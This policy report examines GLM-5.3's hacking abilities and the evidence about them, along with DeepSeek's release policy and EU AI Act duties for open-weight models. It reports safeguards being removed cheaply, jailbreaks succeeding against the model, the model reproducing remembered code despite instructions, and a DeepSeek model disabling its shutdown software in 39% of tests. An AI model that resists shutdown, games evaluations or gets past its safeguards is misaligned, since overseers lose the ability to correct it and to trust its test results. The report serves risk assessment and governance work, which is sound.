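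Anthropic's own Binary Exploitation benchmark tests whether a model can take control of how a program runs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* gives 6% for Mythos Preview and zero for Kimi K3. Four successes against none is weak evidence by itself, because if two equally good models differed on exactly four tasks, all four would favour the same model one time in eight. But Z.ai's scores and CAISI's ranking, which came from different testers, point in the same direction.

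Anthropic's researchers also worked with the model by hand. In one session, it found several previously unknown flaws in a web browser and combined them into an attack that could read files from the computer of anyone who opened a malicious page. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack on Chrome from public information about two known flaws. This took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These are single demonstrations by expert users, so they prove that the models can build such attacks but not how often they would succeed.

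Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, published its results for GLM-5.3 in October. It used 13 scenarios modelled on real incidents, in which a model has to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depend on each other and recover when something fails. The testers used the officially released version, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. In August, Kimi K3 had become the first open-weight model to complete one, according to Realtid's *Kinesisk AI hackade nätverk i test*.

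Closed models did far better on Irregular's scenarios. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon completed 12 of 12, although the scenario sets weren't identical. Both models are newer than GLM-5.3, and one would expect a model close to Mythos Preview to trail them. Open models also seem weakest at long attacks, since GLM-5.2 had lagged further on AISI's simulated networks than on AISI's short tasks.

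Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Reviewers who read the records found that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs they examined. A model that remembers the original program can spot what was changed, but that doesn't help it find flaws that were there from the beginning. This problem affects other tests too, and cutting off the internet, as Z.ai did for most sites in its own tests, doesn't remove what a model remembers. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even when Irregular told it not to.

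High scores on tests built from well-known open-source programs may therefore overstate how well a model finds new flaws. CyberGym could have this weakness, since it uses known vulnerabilities. A model's findings also need checking. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), an article published before the weights came out, cites the original CyberGym paper, in which people checked 759 crashes and confirmed nine new vulnerabilities, or about one for every 84 crashes. The browser flaws in Anthropic's sessions were unknown, so the model could not have remembered them. This makes the sessions better evidence of real discovery than a CyberGym score, though there are few of them.

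### Refusals on a downloaded copy

Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, Çinli yapay zekâ GLM-5.3 konusunda uyardı* reports that Anthropic's researchers, who had no experience of this kind of work, also removed most of the model's refusals with about $4,400 of computing. It adds that others were already sharing versions with the safeguards removed, so most users would not need to spend that money.

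For many attacks, there was little refusal behavior to remove. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks, and GLM-5.2 had refused none of CAISI's exploit-building tasks.

Fasano and colleagues conclude that the "lax safeguards" significantly increase the cyber abilities available to malicious actors. But stricter refusals would probably not have lasted much longer once people had the weights. On 28 August, Z.ai gave up control over who used the model, and better refusal training could not have replaced that control.

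Stored at one byte per parameter, GLM-5.3's weights take up about 753 gigabytes, so holding them requires at least ten 80-gigabyte processors, while gpt-oss-120b fits on one. Tom's Hardware treats the hardware requirement as a practical limit on misuse. It would stop somebody with a home computer, but an organised group can rent the machines. The model's Hugging Face page also lists 37 smaller, compressed versions and 410,074 downloads in a month, and the Flash version built its Chrome attack on a small budget.

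### Competing interests and defensive uses

Anthropic sells closed models, and Tom's Hardware notes that it was considering a stock market listing when it published its findings. A report that a free rival is dangerous could help its business and its case for regulation. The comparison of safeguards needs the most caution, because Anthropic chose the attacks, ran them on its own products and reported that its products did better. Its capability findings are easier to trust, because CAISI put the model at a similar distance behind the leaders and Irregular also recorded its best result for an open-weight model. Anthropic also had little commercial reason to announce that a cheaper model nearly equalled Mythos Preview.

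Z.ai had its own reasons to publish the weights. Open weights had made the company famous, and its shares had risen more than 2,000% between its January listing and late June, as KrASIA reports. A model that defenders can run cheaply on their own machines is also valuable, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems. Alongside the model, Z.ai launched OpenVuln, a service that searches companies' code for flaws, according to an article on traeai.

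The strongest evidence for the defensive case is a public ledger of flaws. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 and security teams in China found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, and that experts reviewed them. Z.ai rates 1,097 of them as medium or high severity. baeke.info (2026) adds that the flaws had gone unnoticed for 26.6 years on average and that the oldest dated from 1981. The software will be safer if its maintainers now fix them.

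Two weeks gave maintainers little time to repair the flaws in the ledger. At the launch Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them and was keeping 2,383 secret, presumably so that maintainers could repair them first. Two weeks later it gave everyone the model that had found them, so attackers could search the same projects and would probably find some of the same flaws. A maintainer who learned of a flaw on 14 August had only those two weeks to write a repair and get users to install it, and many of these projects are probably old and short of staff. Anthropic, by contrast, has kept control of the weights of Mythos Preview. It had opened the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in the five months before its September report.

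### Evidence from real attacks

Laboratory tests don't measure how often criminals use GLM-5.3, since Anthropic ran its experiments in isolated environments and Irregular used simulated networks. The most recent documented case of attackers using an open-weight model is from 2025 and involved a much weaker model. In July of that year, Ukraine's national computer emergency team reported on LameHug, malicious software that spread through emails from a hacked account. It carried written descriptions of tasks and used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to turn them into commands. Infosecurity Magazine links the campaign to the Russian group APT28. Gianpaolo Russo of MITRE, a US research organisation, called it "fairly primitive" and thought it was a trial run.

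LameHug sent its requests to a model hosted through Hugging Face. Investigators could find those requests in the software, and the host could have blocked them. Attackers who run GLM-5.3 on their own machines would leave no such record, and a skilled attack written with its help may look like one written without it. Confirmed cases would be strong evidence of harm, but a lack of them would be weak evidence that misuse is rare.

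Attackers may not need the model's most advanced ability. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single difficult task limits most of the criminal economy, and that a private AI agent could help with many of the tasks involved. On this view, GLM-5.2 was already a serious help to criminals, even though it could not build the hardest attacks, because no provider could watch them use it. Tests of the most difficult step in an attack, such as ExploitBench, would then miss much of the harm.

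### What the two weeks could settle

By 14 August, Z.ai could no longer argue that its model was incapable of serious hacking, because its own launch scores showed otherwise. It also had a weak case that publishing the model would add little marginal risk. In Z.ai's own table, GLM-5.3 scored 22 points higher on ExploitBench than Kimi K3, the best rival open-weight model listed for that benchmark, and two more weeks of testing were unlikely to close that gap. Z.ai therefore had to justify publishing by pointing to safeguards or the benefit to defenders.

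Two weeks was long enough for Z.ai to find out that most of the model's refusals could be removed. A team with the weights, modest computing and no experience could do it, and Z.ai had far more expertise. It had also helped to produce the framework by Tse and colleagues, which calls for testing whether safeguards can be removed. Z.ai may have run such a test in private. If it did, it should have learned that any refusals it added in those two weeks would protect little besides the hosted version.

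The partners could have checked how the model behaved on their own systems, repaired some flaws and reported dangerous uses that Z.ai had missed. They could not have found out what people would later build from GLM-5.3. Post-training had just doubled a score on an unchanged base, a larger gain than Z.ai expected, and two weeks of tests on the finished model could not show how much the next round would add. The tests also could not show that defenders were ready, when more than 2,000 known flaws were still secret.

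If Z.ai had offered GLM-5.3 only as a hosted model until the end of October, it could have read all three outside assessments before deciding whether to release the weights. The last of them, Irregular's, came about two months after the weights. Apart from removing the model's refusals, most of the work by CAISI, Anthropic and Irregular probably needed only access to a hosted model, as the tests of Kimi K3 had in July.

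## Written release rules: DeepSeek's three levels and the EU AI Act

Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 for two weeks before publishing the weights, but didn't say in its model card what result would have stopped the release. A developer can settle that in a written release rule before anyone knows how a model will score. DeepSeek published such a rule on 3 December 2026, in a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The EU AI Act has imposed legal duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

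DeepSeek's policy is a clear change from its earlier practice. In a previous description of its training methods, DeepSeek said it released all its model weights under the permissive MIT licence. In 2025 a person familiar with the company said it had tested its models internally for severe risks, according to SCMP's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, but Chinese developers did not announce such results. When DeepSeek released V3.2 that December, Transformer found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the model's documentation.

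### Three levels in four risk areas

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, where people can no longer steer, change or shut down a model. DeepSeek assigns a separate level in each area, so a model can be at L1 in biology and L2 in hacking. 程 (2026) gives the fullest account of the conditions in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, an article for the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi.

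| Level | The model's ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model in DeepSeek's reference set | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the world frontier | Red-line analysis; strict mitigations, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without guardrails; consideration of a staged release; approval by DeepSeek's AI ethics committee |
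| L3 | At or above the world frontier | No publication unless the red-line analysis finds a safety margin and DeepSeek records it internally |

The analysis compares the risk that remains after mitigation with a red line, the level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. L2 and L3 both require committee approval, according to 刘 (2026) in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, a report for the business outlet Yicai. *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (凤凰网科技, 2026) explains that if the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability.

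The published accounts differ on which models DeepSeek must test without guardrails. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and the Yicai report describe these tests as compulsory for every model whose weights DeepSeek might publish. The Zhidongxi article and a summary by the technology site IT之家 list them only among the conditions for L2. Under the narrower reading, DeepSeek could publish an L1 model after testing it only with filters that people who download it don't have to use.

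### One model at four dates

Suppose DeepSeek finishes a model that scores 60 on a hacking test. The figures below are invented, but the first row is close to the ExploitBench scores Z.ai listed in August 2026 for GLM-5.3 and the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol.

| What has happened | Strongest open model | Frontier | DeepSeek's model | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek finishes its model | 54 | 77 | 60 | L2 |
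| A rival publishes a stronger open model | 62 | 77 | 60 | L1 |
| DeepSeek gives its model more post-training | 62 | 77 | 80 | L3 |
| New closed models appear | 62 | 90 | 80 | L2 |

At first, DeepSeek would have to do a red-line analysis and get its committee's approval. After the rival's release, it could publish the same model without either. More post-training would then raise the model to L3, where DeepSeek has to show a safety margin. But if DeepSeek waited for the next generation of closed models, the model would fall back to L2 with no change in its ability.

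The levels in the other three areas matter too. DeepSeek can't publish a model's knowledge of biology while holding back its hacking ability, because both are in the same weights. In practice, the highest level in any area would have to apply to the whole release.

If DeepSeek's rule had applied to GLM-5.3, the model would have been at L2 on ExploitBench, because in Z.ai's table it beat every other open-weight model but trailed GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai had already staged the release, so it could have met several of the L2 conditions. Now that GLM-5.3's weights are public, a DeepSeek model that was slightly worse at hacking would be at L1 in that area if the reference set includes GLM-5.3. That DeepSeek model might still be able to build complete attacks on its own.

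Inkling's comparison with existing models has the same rising-baseline problem. DeepSeek's policy partially addresses it in two ways. For each harm, the company has to record the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk, along with the likelihood, severity and uncertainty. A red line can also stay fixed when competitors release new models. But according to the published accounts, the red-line analysis applies only to L2 and L3, so it would not automatically cover a model that has become L1 because of someone else's release. DeepSeek could close this gap by repeating the analysis for L1 models whenever the strongest open model improves.

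The frontier moves as well. In August 2026, Webster wrote in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the consensus in Silicon Valley put the leading open Chinese models roughly six months behind the leading American ones. If DeepSeek stays that far behind in every risk area, it will never reach L3, which carries the strictest condition, however dangerous its models become. It would then have to rely mainly on the L2 rules to manage those dangers.

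### What the margin has to cover

A safety margin is useful only if it allows for what the tests missed. In a simple form:

margin = red line − (measured risk + what the tests missed + later improvements)

Suppose DeepSeek sets the red line at 90 on the same hacking test and its model scores 80. Z.ai reported a 30-point gain on ExploitBench from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, which use the same base model. Even half that gain would take DeepSeek's model past the red line. DeepSeek would also have to show how a score of 90 relates to actual harm, which depends on attackers and defences as well as the model's ability.

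None of the accounts explains how DeepSeek measures the margin. 程 treats measuring it as an unsolved problem for the whole industry. If DeepSeek published the red line, the score and its allowance for later improvements, outsiders could at least dispute them. An internal record lets staff check whether the company followed its own procedure, but it doesn't help outsiders judge whether the margin was large enough.

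It is also unclear from the accounts whether DeepSeek tests fine-tuned versions. Testing without service guardrails removes the filters around a model but not the refusals trained into its weights. If DeepSeek tests only the original weights, those refusals could hide dangerous abilities, as refusals did when OpenAI tested the released gpt-oss on biology.

DeepSeek says it filters its pre-training data, a mitigation that can last after release, but none of the accounts specifies what the company removes.

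The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, from DeepSeek's management and its safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts if necessary. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep voluntary promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests. Committee approval shows who is responsible for a decision, but it doesn't improve the test behind it.

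The disclosure rule could be more useful. With each release, DeepSeek must publish a model card that confirms it has assessed the model, lists the risk areas it covered, and summarises the test results, including any from outsiders. The card must also give the main conclusions and the reasons for releasing the model. Thinking Machines published no dangerous-capability scores in Inkling's cards, so a card with this information could be a real improvement. But the summary could be as short as "the remaining risk is acceptable", which would add almost nothing.

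Outside groups have begun to test DeepSeek's models. The company commissioned Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, and Concordia published its report on 25 November. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, tested V4.1 Flash-1017 without funding or special access from DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that, after a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When Fangcun explicitly told the model to allow shutdown, the figure fell to 2%.

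That result matters for open weights because anyone running a copy can leave the instruction out. Fangcun also found that the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so its behaviour in normal use may differ. The group tested the model through DeepSeek's public API and did not examine fine-tuned copies. These results support DeepSeek's decision to rate loss of control separately, but the company will need to test under many different instructions for that rating to be reliable.

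### Other Chinese developers

Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Tencent have also limited what people can do with some of their models, mostly through access and licence terms. In 2026, Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks the reason was most likely commercial, since Alibaba wants customers to use its cloud services. With Qwen 3.8, the company went back to publishing the weights of its top models but, like Moonshot before it, asked outside companies that host them for a share of their revenue.

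A revenue share gives a developer a reason to keep track of large hosts, but it doesn't show what a private user could do with the model. Moonshot did something more useful for testers by offering Kimi K3 as a hosted model first.

Tencent's licence for Hunyuan-A13B, an open-weight model from 2025, excludes users in the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. The exclusion may limit the company's legal exposure, but copies of the weights work equally well there.

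The Chinese government could impose a common rule. Webster argues that it has the power to stop domestic companies from publishing weights and evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He expects it to intervene only if the security risks that remain after mitigation outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. Officials may feel able to wait partly because American developers are further ahead and will probably meet new dangers first.

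### Which EU duties an open model escapes

The AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. Putting weights online for download can count as offering the model. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act links to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

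That definition resembles DeepSeek's L3, but the Act also presumes that a model has such abilities if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations.

Articles 53 to 55 of the Act set out developers' duties. The developer of an open model is exempt from some of them if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk.

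| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies building on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if the developer is outside the EU | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
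| Test the model, and assess and reduce systemic risks | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack | No | Yes |

The two duties that always remain can help researchers. For example, a summary of the training data might help them investigate a problem like the abuse images in the index used for Stable Diffusion. But neither duty requires the developer to test what the model can do, so these articles add almost no evidence about misuse for an open-source model below the systemic-risk level.

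A model doesn't have to be harmless to fall below that level. OpenAI used 2.1 million processor-hours to train gpt-oss-120b. If each processor carried out 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, an assumption made only for this estimate, the total would be:

2.1 × 10⁶ hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is less than a third of the Act's threshold. The legal total could be higher, because the Commission also counts some other computing, such as generating synthetic training data. On this estimate, though, the presumption of systemic risk would not cover a model that OpenAI considered worth a worst-case fine-tuning test. The developer could legally publish the model without such a test unless the Commission designated it or found another basis for treating it as a systemic risk.

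The amount of computation used to train a model is easy to check and hard to dispute, so it is a convenient first filter. But it becomes a worse guide to danger as developers learn to build more capable models with the same computation. A small model trained to work with viruses might deserve more attention than a much larger chatbot.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act's duty to test models with systemic risk is broad. The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives details. According to the European Union (2025), developers can rely on this chapter to comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the legal duties another way.

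The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. DeepSeek's four areas are nearly identical. Its tests, much like the Code's, measure what a model can do, whether it tends to do it and whether mitigations work. A company that follows DeepSeek's policy might therefore already collect some of the information European regulators want, although this similarity does not show that the policy complies with the Act.

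Signatories to the Code must consider how people are likely to use the model and what other software they are likely to connect it to. Their tests should match the tools available in that setting and the skill of realistic attackers. The Code lists fine-tuning as one way to bring out a model's abilities. Signatories must also consider how easily the safeguards could be removed, given their release plans.

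This requirement could substantially improve the evidence. A developer that tested an open-weight model only as a polite chatbot with its refusals intact would have trouble claiming that its tests matched realistic attackers. But "expected" settings are the ones the developer can imagine, and a user may attach a tool that nobody has built yet. The developer also decides, at least at first, which attackers are realistic.

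The Code uses safety margins to deal with some of this uncertainty. A developer defines levels of risk and decides which it will accept. The margin has to allow for improvements after testing, for tests that fail to bring out the model's full ability, and for people bypassing or switching off safeguards. These are the main weaknesses of tests on open weights, and naming them demands more of a developer than recording an unspecified margin internally. But the Code doesn't say how large the margin should be. A developer that expects attackers to remove all refusals should give refusals no weight when setting its margin, and would still need to estimate how much fine-tuning or a better harness could add to the model's abilities.

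The Code differs from DeepSeek's policy in another important way. It lets developers skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, if their new model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The reference model must either have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result or have been on the market before the Code appeared, and there must be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Being public is not enough alone. The developer also needs enough information to compare the two models.

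This means that if a rival recklessly publishes a dangerous model, its score doesn't automatically become the new standard of safety. But the Code is less strict about protecting weights from theft. A model is exempt from that commitment if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. The exemption makes sense for theft, since a thief would gain little, but being less capable than a downloadable model would be a bad reason to publish the weights if both models were dangerous.

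The Code also requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a report, normally by the time of release, explaining the model's test results, the mitigations and the decision to accept the remaining risk. Unlike DeepSeek's public model card, this report goes to a regulator that can ask for more evidence. That is a better check than approval by the developer's own committee, even if the public never sees the full report.

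After release, developers must keep looking for new risks. They can study user feedback, public forums, software repositories and research, and they should give suitable outside evaluators access to versions with few safeguards unless a comparable safe model makes this unnecessary. Signatories generally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days of learning of them, depending on the kind of harm.

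DeepSeek similarly commits, in less detail, to following public reports and research about its released models. Either kind of monitoring would probably find a popular modified model on Hugging Face, but not one that a criminal group keeps private.

### When does someone who changes a model become responsible for it?

The AI Act calls the company responsible for a model its provider. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become a provider too, with duties limited to the modification. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission proposed this test:

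computation used for the modification > one third of the computation used to train the original model

If the modifier can't find out how much computation went into training the original model, and the original poses systemic risk, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ operations instead. At the processor speed assumed above and $2 per processor-hour, that would cost about $4.6 million. For gpt-oss-120b, one third of the reported training computation would be 700,000 processor-hours, or $1.4 million.

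A modifier can change a model's behaviour for far less than the $4.6 million. Anthropic's researchers removed most of GLM-5.3's refusals for about $4,400, roughly a thousandth of that amount. Running 100,000 practice attempts, which might help bring a model like GLM-5.2 closer to GLM-5.3, would cost an illustrative $600,000, or 13% of the $4.6 million. In either case, the modifier could make a model much more useful for cyberattacks without becoming a provider.

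There are good reasons for a high threshold. With a low one, a hospital that adapts a model to its records or a volunteer who trains it on a language with few speakers might have to write documents meant for large AI companies. A low threshold would do little about criminals, who are unlikely to file the documents. Computation is also easier to measure than a change in how dangerous a model is. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications would meet the threshold in 2025 and expected the number to grow.

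But the rule assigns responsibility by the size of a modification, while the danger depends on its effect. A small change can remove a model's refusals, and a large one can be harmless, such as training that improves its Dutch. The original developer therefore needs to account for small modifications in its own tests. If the model poses systemic risk, the Act and the Code give regulators grounds to demand this. If it doesn't, and the open-source exemption applies, these model rules don't require either the original developer or someone who makes a small modification to measure its effects.

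The Commission could keep the one-third test for paperwork and add a narrower duty for people who publish modified models. Anyone who advertises the removal of safeguards, or trains a model specifically for hacking, could have to report a few relevant tests, however little compute they used. This would improve the evidence about public variants, but it would be difficult to enforce against anonymous uploaders and, if badly drafted, could cover legitimate security research.

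A developer can also shift responsibility by clearly excluding the EU, as Tencent did with Hunyuan-A13B. Under the guidelines, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there can then become the model's provider. Regulators can reach that company, but it may know little about the original training data and lack the money for a serious worst-case test. The duty could therefore fall on a company less able than the developer to produce good evidence.

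### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI released gpt-oss. The Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later, on 2 August 2026. If a model was on the market before 2 August 2025, its developer has until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to DeepSeek R1-0528, for example, but not to gpt-oss or GLM-5.3.

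Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and require developers to reduce risks. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers can improve the evidence if officials use them to ask for missing fine-tuning results, check how a developer chose its margin or repeat a doubtful test. A fine for late paperwork would establish who was at fault but add little evidence about the model.

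The Commission can download an open-weight model and test it without relying on the developer's servers, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 in the United States. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could remove the official download and discourage European companies from using the model, but it could not delete private copies. The Commission would therefore need good evidence of a model's danger before the weights are published, when the developer may not yet have given it a report.
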